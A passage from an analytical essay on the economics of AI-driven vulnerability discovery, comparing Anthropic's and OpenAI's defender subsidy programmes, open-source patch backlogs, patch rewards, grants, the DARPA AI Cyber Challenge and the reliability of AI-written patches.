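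Insurance could give another party a reason to scan. If a contract holds $100,000 and has a 0.1% chance of being emptied in a year, its insurer expects to pay out $100 that year. If a $3 scan catches half of such flaws and the developers fix them, it saves the insurer an expected $50, so the insurer should pay for the scan or require one. But developers often copy code from one another, so a single flaw can produce many claims at once. Insurers would also struggle to cover anonymous developers, who could plant a flaw and rob their own contracts.

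### What carries over to ordinary software

The break-even condition applies to any software, but its terms are harder to measure outside smart contracts. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), a similar test for ordinary programs, uses flaws for which 25 open-source projects had paid 40 bounties. A bounty shows what a software maker was willing to pay, which may differ greatly from what an attacker would gain.

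Attackers also find it harder to make money from a flaw in ordinary software. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network has to steal something saleable or extort a ransom, and the hospital may lose far more than the attacker gains. The attacker's advantage over an honest finder may therefore be much smaller than tenfold. In the earlier Chrome example, selling to a broker was worth only 3.6 times Google's reward. Defenders of ordinary software can probably compete with bounties that are smaller relative to the harm.

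Ordinary software is also easier to patch than smart contracts, but its fixes take longer to reach users. When developers replace the code of an upgradeable contract, every user is protected immediately, whereas some wolfSSL users were still waiting for a fix after four months.

Anyone can test a smart contract on a private copy of the blockchain or test a program they can download, but testing a company's website without permission may be a crime because it runs on the company's machines. Rescue is even harder to apply to other software. A well-meaning stranger can move money out of a contract and give it back, but would have to break into millions of routers to patch them, and few legal systems would excuse that.

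## Credits, early access and free scans for defenders

Gervais and Zhou suggested giving AI scanners to the owners of smart contracts, who can lose as much as a thief can gain. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar for ordinary software. Their schemes combine three kinds of subsidy that make it cheaper for defenders to search for flaws.

Credits give the holder free or discounted use of an AI model. A water utility with $50,000 in credits can scan its own code without paying for the computing, but it can't use the credits to hire someone to fix what the scan finds.

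Early or less restricted access lets selected defenders use a model before others can, or without some of the filters that normally block security work. Large companies benefit most, because they can easily pay for the computing but have no other way to get the model.

An AI company can also run the model itself and give away only the results, such as a list of flaws or a suggested patch, so recipients can't ask the model to write an attack.

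Credits and free scans raise *d*, the rate at which defenders find flaws. AI companies restrict access to their strongest models to hold down *a*, the rate at which attackers find them. Neither measure directly changes *f*, the rate at which fixes reach users' machines.

### What Anthropic offers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations.

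In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

On 21 August Anthropic began letting business customers have the newer Claude Mythos 5 scan their code without getting access to the model itself. They paid the usual price and received a list of flaws with suggested patches. On the same day the company announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) lists three uses for the credits: patching flaws in popular projects, automating scans and patches in ways that others can copy, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack.

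Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three levels require a paid account.

| Level | Who may apply | What it allows | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Checking flaws, analysing malicious programs, responding to attacks | No default limit |
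| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and building exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | The riskiest authorised tests | Up to 25 |

Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days. It reviews Specialized applications together with the US government and sets no target for them.

In a test with 50 attack tasks, Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 for ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5, 46 for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the tasks. These access levels fit poorly with bug bounties, because Google and Apple pay most for working exploit chains, and an independent researcher can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover building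 them.

Two days later Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects for free. Maintainers must apply, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service favours established projects that many others depend on. No human reviews the model's reports before maintainers receive them. The service is meant for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws, and maintainers can pause it at any time.

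*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. They judged 85 valid, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

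### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI's schemes are similar but emphasise credits more. In April 2026 it offered selected organisations a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and $10 million in credits, according to Developments Today's *A cyber defense program built around controlled access*. In May it launched Daybreak, a service for defenders whose identity and purpose it has checked (Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026)). Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's general models for common defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive jobs. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had been approved by the time Help Net Security published *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

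In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access for defenders with little money, starting in the United States. OpenAI wants them to use this access within six months, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Operators of critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply. The $1 billion is presumably the value at OpenAI's own prices, so the scheme may cost it much less.

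After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI made a much smaller offer of up to $1 million in credits, plus technical help, to the affected states and utilities. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, state and utility staff used the support to check code and settings, write patches and confirm that the fixes worked while the water kept running. These teams owned the systems they were scanning, so they could act on the results immediately.

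### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic publishes figures for its own scans of open-source software, but not for its partners' work on their own products. The table shows the figures from its dashboard on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
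| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of reports |

Nearly two thirds of the reports had no outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once. Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives. The 94% confirmation rate doesn't apply to them or to the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has checked. Many confirmed flaws remain unreported, partly because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

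Reviewers are falling behind. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported just over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November, there were almost 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews.

Maintainers are falling behind too. On 22 May, 164 days earlier, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. The average flow since then is

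(5,087 − 1,596) / 164 ≈ 21 reports a day

(629 − 97) / 164 ≈ 3 known fixes a day

At this rate, the number of reports without a known fix grows by about 18 a day. There were 4,458 in November, and maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them even if Anthropic sent no more.

The true backlog of flaws could be smaller. Some of the unreviewed reports are probably wrong, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without Anthropic noticing. But maintainers received more reports than the November total shows. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many of its reports after finding that they duplicated one another. Maintainers had already received those reports and may have spent time on them.

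The dashboard also counts a patch once it is released, whether or not users have received it. The wolfSSL fix counted from April, when Debian's stable users still had months to wait for it. None of these figures measures how many machines are safer.

### What partners found in their own products

The partners' results look much better, but outsiders can't check most of them. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). This figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The count of flaws doesn't show how many of them the partners have fixed.

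Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Business customers using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic, which reports both results, says businesses patch faster than open-source projects because they are fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

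These comparisons are rough, because a company may count easy fixes that an open-source project would never call vulnerabilities. Still, the gap between 100 fixes a day and three is large, and a better scanner can't explain it, because the business customers had the weaker model. Subsidised scans seem to produce fixes quickly when the organisation running them also owns the code and employs people who can change it.

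### VulnCheck's criticism

The best-known outside criticism comes from VulnCheck, whose researcher Patrick Garrity has tracked Anthropic's findings since April. In November VulnCheck argued that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers with findings of little value. Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings had 217 marked as fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, the company added 11,813 candidates but marked only 15 more as fixed.

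Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Poireault (2026) covered the criticism in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. But KIberblick, a German site that runs its own AI search for flaws, compared VulnCheck's numbers with the dashboard in *Glasswing* (2026). It found that the dashboard's 629 patches include the 217 in the ledger, so VulnCheck had used the narrower count. VulnCheck has itself found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, which supports the higher figure. Comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates also makes little sense, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

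The time it takes to patch software explains less of the low number of fixes now than it did in May, when Anthropic reasonably said that it was still early in the usual 90-day period and that it expected many more patches. If reports arrived evenly, about 1,900 of the 5,087 were less than 90 days old in November. Even if every known patch was for an older report, maintainers had fixed only about a fifth of the older reports.

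Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when the flaw matches another of its own findings, and it separately handles flaws that a project already knew about. This doesn't fit VulnCheck's explanation for the jump in duplicates, which is that other people found the flaws first. The jump is poor evidence of rediscovery, but it does suggest that Anthropic was slow to sort its own findings.

Under the same definitions, Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the defect exists, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer will never want to fix it. The confirmation rate could therefore rise to 94% while duplicates and withdrawals multiplied. A maintainer who wants to know how many reports are worth reading needs a stricter measure.

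curl's results are closer to that. Of the 45 reports in Anthropic's November batch, curl had published 34 when VulnCheck wrote. It had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. So curl turned down about three quarters of those it had decided on, whereas Anthropic's testers had found one invalid report in 97. The testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, and used Anthropic's criteria instead of each project's own rules about what counts as a vulnerability. curl is also an unusually hard target because so many people have already scanned it. Other projects will probably reject fewer reports than curl did, but more than one in 97.

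VulnCheck also holds the low number of exploited flaws against Anthropic, but early fixes would keep that number low too.

| Figure | Who counted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 flaws in partners' software | Anthropic, from a survey of some partners | Outsiders can't check it, and it doesn't show fixes |
| 629 patched open-source flaws | Anthropic | Misses unannounced fixes and ignores installation |
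| 442 CVE records, two exploited | VulnCheck | Misses flaws without a CVE record and unnoticed attacks |
| 19 of 34 reports rejected | curl's maintainers | Covers one heavily searched project |

VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. curl's maintainers have less to gain, but they are tired of vulnerability reports, which may also bias them.

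### Who gets the head start

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their best security models so that defenders can repair important software before attackers have models as good. How much this helps depends partly on whose software is scanned early.

Anthropic's choice of partners makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible. A fix in a major browser or operating system reaches hundreds of millions of users, and those products mostly update themselves. But Apple and Google could afford scans without credits. Companies like these benefited mainly from the access, and the credits would have helped a hospital or a small software maker more.

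The selection leaves out much of the software that attackers target, such as WordPress add-ons. OSS Scanner requires an established project of critical importance, so a small add-on is unlikely to qualify. FatFs, the storage-card library, might qualify, but a core maintainer has to apply, and its maintainer wasn't answering messages. Its users would need someone else to pay for both the scan and the repair.

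Governments also influence who gets access. The US government once issued an export-control order to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Europe gained access to Mythos only after a standoff, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). A hospital in a country without access benefits from patches to any software it shares with American hospitals, but it can't scan its own systems with the model.

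### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Open-weight models are the greatest concern because anyone can download them and run them privately, so no company can block a request or close an account. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

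Mythos Preview went to its first partners by early April, so on this estimate attackers could download a comparable model from about October or November. Organisations that joined in June had a lead of four or five months. Projects that joined OSS Scanner in October had almost no lead, although the scanner uses newer models than Mythos Preview.

A six-month lead is long enough for some flaws. The wolfSSL fix reached the queue for Debian's current stable release 113 days after Anthropic reported the flaw. But for a finding from April that was still waiting for review in November, the six months had passed before the maintainer heard about it.

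Defenders can renew their lead each time a stronger model comes out if they get it first and search the same code again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber helped find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026), months after Mozilla had fixed the 271 from its work with Mythos Preview. Each new model therefore gives defenders more flaws to fix, and they have about half a year before attackers can find the same flaws with a downloadable model.

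Defenders may have a much shorter lead over the most capable attackers. XBOW built its Chrome exploit chain with a publicly available OpenAI model in August, only four months after Glasswing began. A government can also train its own model or use a skilled team. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found both of the flaws that PHP's maintainers went on to fix, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. If two friendly firms could find them at around the same time, an attacker might have too.

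### Cheaper search when fixing is slow

A search subsidy can still help a maintainer who has no time to fix more flaws, by finding serious flaws to fix before minor ones. Suppose a maintainer has 60 hours for security every three months. Checking a report takes one hour, a fix takes five, and one report in ten describes a serious flaw. The maintainer checks every report, then fixes the serious flaws first.

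| Reports | Hours spent checking | Flaws fixed | Serious flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 40 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Going from 10 reports to 40 reduces the total number of fixes but quadruples the number of serious flaws fixed. Beyond 40, every extra report takes time from serious repairs. The maintainer could stop reading at that point, which is why the option to pause OSS Scanner matters. A maintainer who has to answer every report, as is customary, can't stop early to protect their time.

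The benefit would be greater if the reports came with reliable severity ratings, because the maintainer could then skip most of the checking. So far the ratings have not been reliable. KIberblick quotes VulnCheck figures in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. When nearly every finding is rated urgent, the ratings give maintainers little help in deciding what to read first.

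Better checking before a report goes out might help more. KIberblick says that it verifies every finding from its own AI search and sends a demonstration with each. Projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Those findings were spread over 15 projects, and the average of eight per project is about the same as Anthropic's 7.5, so volume may not be the main reason for Anthropic's low fix rate. But these are KIberblick's own figures for a much smaller group of projects, and some of Anthropic's batches were much larger than its average.

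Credits can pay for part of this checking and for drafting patches. Anthropic lists patching first among the uses of its $35 million fund. In November, OpenAI announced a tool called Daybreak Defense Factory to help prepare fixes faster, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). A person still has to decide whether each patch is right. The Next Web points out that credits help only projects that already have people to use them.

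If the recipients of the $35 million spent it all on searching, they could easily make the backlog worse. The money would buy about 1,750 scans like the $20,000 one of OpenBSD, which would produce 70,000 findings at 40 per scan. Maintainers make about 1,200 known fixes a year in response to Anthropic's reports, and at that rate 70,000 findings would take more than 50 years to fix. Most projects are smaller than OpenBSD and would yield fewer findings, but even 7,000 would be more than Anthropic has reported so far.

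Repairing PHP went better because the help continued after the flaws were found. Over about two months, the project's maintainers wrote and released the fixes while OpenAI, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others contributed research, technical support and coordination. They also prepared protections for users before the flaws became public. This work took many skilled people's time for a handful of flaws in one very important project, while Anthropic's reports alone cover 680 projects.

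## Paying for triage and fixes instead of discoveries

Unlike the help that PHP received, most AI subsidies pay only for searching. A hypothetical project might find 100 flaws a month, check 40 and fix ten. Another $10,000 in AI credits might help it find 200, but it would still fix ten. If each fix takes $2,500 of labour, spending the $10,000 on labour instead would pay for four more fixes. Once the project could fix 40 flaws a month, checking would become the bottleneck, and any further money should go to checking.

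### What an accepted fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of defensive work into five parts.

| Cost | What it covers | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| *C_G*, generating | AI and computing | Number of runs |
| *C_V*, validating | Reproducing candidates and removing duplicates | All candidates |
| *C_I*, proving impact | Showing that an attacker could use the flaw | Confirmed flaws |
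| *C_R*, packaging | Preparing a patch, tests and an explanation | Confirmed flaws |
| *C_T*, reviewing | Setting priorities, reviewing the patch and releasing it | Confirmed flaws |

If *N* is the number of candidates and *π* is the share that are real vulnerabilities,

cost per accepted fix = (*C_G* + *C_V* + *C_R* + *C_T*) / (*N* × *π*)

The formula omits *C_I* because a maintainer can accept a fix without seeing a working attack.

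In early 2026 Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 described vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not publish the cost. For illustration, Pesoli and colleagues assume that such a search costs $5,000 to $20,000 and that checking a report takes half an hour to two hours. The table below uses $10,000 and one hour, with each hour of work costing $150. It also uses guesses of eight hours to prepare each fix and ten to review and release it. In the last column, a cheaper search produces twice as many candidates but no more real flaws.

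| | Original search | Search costs a tenth as much | Cheaper search, more false candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Validating | $16,800 | $16,800 | $33,600 |
| Packaging | $26,400 | $26,400 | $26,400 |
| Reviewing | $33,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Cost per accepted fix | $3,918 | $3,509 | $4,273 |

Making the search ten times cheaper lowers the cost of a fix by only 10%. If the cheaper model is less accurate, each fix costs more than before. Halving the human hours would lower the original cost by 44%.

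The model counts only the burden that real flaws place on the recipient, but curl's maintainers also spend hours on reports they reject. The model therefore understates the burden on projects that receive unchecked reports.

The developers' workload also depends on who validates the reports and prepares the fixes. If the finder does both, Firefox's developers spend 220 hours on the 22 flaws, or ten hours per fix. If the finder sends only the 112 reports, the developers spend 508 hours, or 23 per fix. Pesoli and colleagues therefore suggest judging programmes by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. They argue that companies that depend on open-source software should pay for all the work needed to produce a finished package, which would include the patch, a test, the reason for the change and a description of any risk of breaking other programs.

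### Owners with staff, and volunteers

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox releases in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The total includes the 271 it found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla also had to connect the search tool to its systems for removing duplicates, assigning bugs, and testing and releasing patches. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla describes long days of work over several months.

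Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to its *Stronger with every update* (2026). AI drafts fixes for most of the flaws, and other AI agents criticise the drafts and write tests before a developer reviews them. Checking a report used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour, and Google estimates that automating much of this work saves hundreds of hours a month. Money for triage can therefore go towards better software as well as staff.

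In May, Anthropic reported that businesses using its scanning tool, Claude Security, on their own code had patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had sent them, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic also reported that flaws of this severity took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably leaves out those still unpatched, which makes the process look faster than it was.

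Open-source projects can fix vulnerabilities quickly when someone is available to do the work. Firefox and most of Chrome are open source, and both have paid staff. Small projects can be fast too. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight security fixes within hours of receiving private reports, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

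### Rewards for merged patches

The most direct way to encourage fixes is to pay for them, as Google does for selected open-source projects. The amounts below come from a 2025 version of Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules*.

| Type of patch | Most important projects | Other eligible projects |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated, and almost certain to prevent major vulnerabilities | $15,000 | $5,000 |
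| Moderately complex, with strong security benefits | $7,500 | $1,337 |
| Modest, or with speculative benefits | $2,000 | $500 |
| Small but useful | $500 | $100 |

The maintainers must accept the patch and keep it for a month before its author can claim the reward. An author can claim for at most three patches a month. Google won't intervene if the maintainers reject a patch. If they accept it, Google may split the reward between them and the author, especially if the patch took a lot of their time. Maintainers can also claim for patches to their own projects.

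These terms fit the bottleneck better than an ordinary bounty because a report without a fix earns nothing. But the programme mainly rewards changes that prevent whole groups of flaws, such as isolating a risky component, while a patch for a single vulnerability only "may qualify". That priority is sensible for long-term security but does little for a maintainer with 50 separate flaws to fix.

The limit of three patches also protects Google's reviewers more than the maintainers. With AI, someone could send 50 patches to different projects and claim rewards for the best three that are accepted, but maintainers would still have to read the other 47. Sharing the reward helps maintainers only if they can count on getting a share, and a maintainer who spends three hours reviewing a $500 patch may get none of the money.

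Google has also added incentives for fixes to its bounties. In 2026 it changed its Chrome and Android programmes to pay extra for reports that propose a patch, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M exploits*. In March it began requiring stronger evidence, such as a merged patch, for some reports to its open-source bounty (CSO Online, 2026). The Internet Bug Bounty reserved 20% of its awards for fixes before it paused. None of these programmes has published evidence that users get fixes sooner.

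### Grants and salaries

Grants can pay reviewers and maintainers for their time, whether or not a particular patch succeeds. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security. Two Linux Foundation initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), they plan to help maintainers handle AI-generated reports with tools that fit each project's workflow. Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants totaling over $20 million, some of which paid for audits and for security experts to work within projects.

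In the Firefox example, preparing and reviewing a fix takes 18 hours at $150 an hour, or $2,700. At that rate, fixes for all 4,458 of Anthropic's reports without a known patch would cost about $12 million, almost exactly the size of the March grant. Some of the reports are wrong, and the money has other uses, but the backlog still looks affordable next to the $100 million in credits that Anthropic promised its Glasswing partners.

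Finding people who can do the work would be harder. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said when the grant was announced that money alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for open-source security teams. He expected OpenSSF's existing staff and projects to help maintainers process the reports.

Governments can fund maintenance too. Germany's federally funded Sovereign Tech Agency commissions work on widely used open-source software and pays some maintainers through a fellowship. Public money makes sense for a shared library that no single company has enough reason to support. It may also be steadier than corporate money. Pesoli and colleagues worry that companies will fund open-source security only while AI makes it good marketing.

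### Hired teams

A sponsor can also hire outsiders to check findings and write patches. Trail of Bits, a security company, assigned dozens of engineers to open-source projects in partnership with OpenAI. In the first week, they worked on 19 projects and proposed 64 changes, of which maintainers merged 37. They also filed 51 public bug reports, and maintainers closed 19 of them with a fix.

The company got a far larger share of its work merged in a week than Anthropic's 12% patch rate might suggest, but many of its changes were tests, new features or general improvements. The help also took a lot of engineering time, about 39 hours per merged change if 36 engineers each worked 40 hours. That estimate ignores the private reports and the changes that maintainers merged later.

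Trail of Bits found that written guidance from a project made AI reports much more accurate. One cryptography project's documentation explained which behaviour its developers considered a security problem, which greatly reduced false positives. Without such guidance, the models tended to rate everything critical. A sponsor could pay an expert to spend a week writing such a document with a maintainer, and the project would benefit every time someone scanned its code.

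### Prizes and the AI Cyber Challenge

Prizes can pay for better repair tools. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems had to find and fix flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring.

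| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct judgement on somebody else's report | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the evidence for one flaw | –7 to 7 |

Slower submissions earned fewer points, and a system lost some of its points on a program if many of its submissions for that program were wrong. The penalty for occasional mistakes was small, and even a system that was right half the time lost only 6%. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers also checked patches by hand after the contest, so a patch that only passed the automatic tests did not count.

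The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68% of the total. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). All 11 were in Java programs, and the systems produced no patches for the six real flaws in C code.

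DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but that covers every kind of successful submission, including proofs and judgements on reports. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending on AI and computing as $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws patched. Several teams often worked on the same flaw, so one good system would presumably cost less. Neither figure includes the engineers who built the systems or the $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams.

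Theori would have come second without the accuracy penalty, but only about 32% of its patches were correct, so it finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits and won $1.5 million less. The penalty did not stop Theori from submitting bad patches. Maintainers cannot impose such a penalty on people who send them poor AI patches, but a sponsor could reduce those people's later rewards.

DARPA then offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. A team could earn up to $10,000 per project, and DARPA tracked how each team worked with the maintainers. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and DARPA had awarded $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per flaw, which is not cheap if the prizes are judged only by flaws found. But all seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, so others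 can use them without paying for the research again.

### How well AI-written patches hold up

AI patches have improved, but checking them is still difficult. If they were reliable, sponsors could pay mainly for computing, and maintainers would have little to do.

After the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues tested two general patching tools on the same planted flaws. Experts judged 38% to 46% of the patches wrong even though they had passed all the automatic checks. The two highest-scoring contest systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. One bad patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Others limited how many times a loop could run without correcting the mistake that made it run forever.

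These tests used a model from early 2025. More recently, *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on 213 repair tasks. It changed the surrounding code so that a model could not simply repeat a patch it had seen in training, and it used flaws whose cause was somewhere other than where the program crashed. It then applied increasingly strict checks.

| Check | Tasks passed by the best three systems |
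|---|---|
| The original attack no longer works | More than 97% |
| Related attacks no longer work either | 75–82% |
| The program also still behaves correctly | About half |

All 11 systems failed the same 67 tasks. The results show that a sponsor who pays whenever the original attack stops working would pay for many bad patches. The researchers chose hard cases on purpose, so the results don't mean that half of all AI patches are wrong.

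Restricted models may already be better at patching. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) rates them as expert-level at it and public models as merely capable. But the maintainer of a small library is unlikely to have access to a restricted model.

A faulty patch can still save time if the maintainer can review it quickly. If writing a fix takes *w* hours and reviewing an AI patch takes *r*, the AI patch saves time on average as long as

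share of wrong patches < 1 − *r*/*w*

If a maintainer needs five hours to write a fix and two to review an AI patch, AI patches save time on average as long as fewer than 60% are wrong, because the maintainer can discard a wrong patch and write the fix as before. If review takes four hours, the limit falls to 20%. Both limits assume that the reviewer catches every mistake, so the real ones are lower.

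Google uses its patching system, CodeMender, with these costs in mind. When it launched the system in October 2025, human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, according to Google DeepMind (2025). In July 2026 Google connected it to OSS-Fuzz, its free testing service for open-source software. Maintainers of C and C++ programs can now receive a proposed patch with a report of a memory flaw. Google's engineers still review the patches during the trial, and the system sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code.

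*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains these precautions by noting that many AI patches have taken maintainers more time than they saved. Google has not published how many of the new patches maintainers accept, which would be the best evidence of whether the precautions work.

### The work that nobody counts

Besides writing patches, maintainers review other people's code, improve tests, write documentation and help users update. These jobs are harder to count than patches, so paying per patch can draw people away from them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this multitask problem in 1991.

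For example, a maintainer might have ten hours a week and split them equally between patching and reviewing new code. Each hour of patching prevents $100 of expected harm, and each hour of review prevents $150. A sponsor then offers $80 for every hour's worth of patches. If the maintainer spends all ten hours on patching, the five extra hours prevent $500 of harm, but the five lost hours of review would have prevented $750. The sponsor gets twice as many patches, but users are $250 a week worse off overall.

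People may also split one repair into several patches or choose the easiest repairs. In the worst case, someone could add a flaw and later collect a reward for removing it. Google's panel can refuse trivial patches, and the one-month wait gives maintainers time to notice some harmful ones. But the wait won't reveal a patch that fixes only part of a flaw, and careful judging takes experts' time.

Holmström and Milgrom's analysis favours weaker rewards, or a fixed salary, when important work is hard to measure. A sponsor could also separate the jobs by paying outside engineers for each good patch and giving maintainers a salary for review, so that nobody has to choose between writing patches and reviewing them. People may do less work on a fixed salary, but this is less of a worry with maintainers who have worked for years without pay.

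### When money cannot buy the maintainer's time

Many maintainers have another job. If someone has only one free evening a week, a $5,000 grant won't give them a second unless their employer lets them work fewer hours. A full salary might persuade them to leave the job, but leaving for a one-year grant is risky. Others may not want the deadlines and paperwork that come with a contract.

A maintainer who can review five patches a month will accept at most five, whether sponsors pay people to write ten or 100. Sponsors could instead pay somebody the maintainer trusts to share the reviewing. The maintainer has to train that person first, which may slow reviews for a while, but afterwards the project can accept more fixes every month.

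This also requires a maintainer who answers messages, and FatFs lacked one. The manufacturers that use the library could jointly pay someone to maintain a separate repaired copy, but somebody would still have to persuade them to switch to it.

Outside security experts sometimes can't get access to an organization's systems even when their time is paid for. Theori has signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators thought their own security teams were enough, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission.

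### Paying until users have the fix

Patch rewards end when a project accepts the code, before users are any safer. A patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, so paying only to release it sooner may prevent very few attacks, as the earlier race example showed.

Google can speed up both the release and the installation of Chrome fixes. It says it takes one to two days to check and fix a vulnerability, then test and release the fix, and that waiting for users to restart the browser adds significantly to the risk. It is testing two security releases a week and developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs.

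No single party controls when users of an open-source library install a fix. A sponsor could hold back part of each reward until the fix reaches the main Linux distributions, then pay it to the people who adapt the fix for older versions. The wolfSSL fix took more than three months to reach Debian's stable release. Even a modest payment to Debian's developers that shortened this delay might have protected more users than a larger reward for the patch itself.

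## Who learns of an unpatched flaw, and for how long

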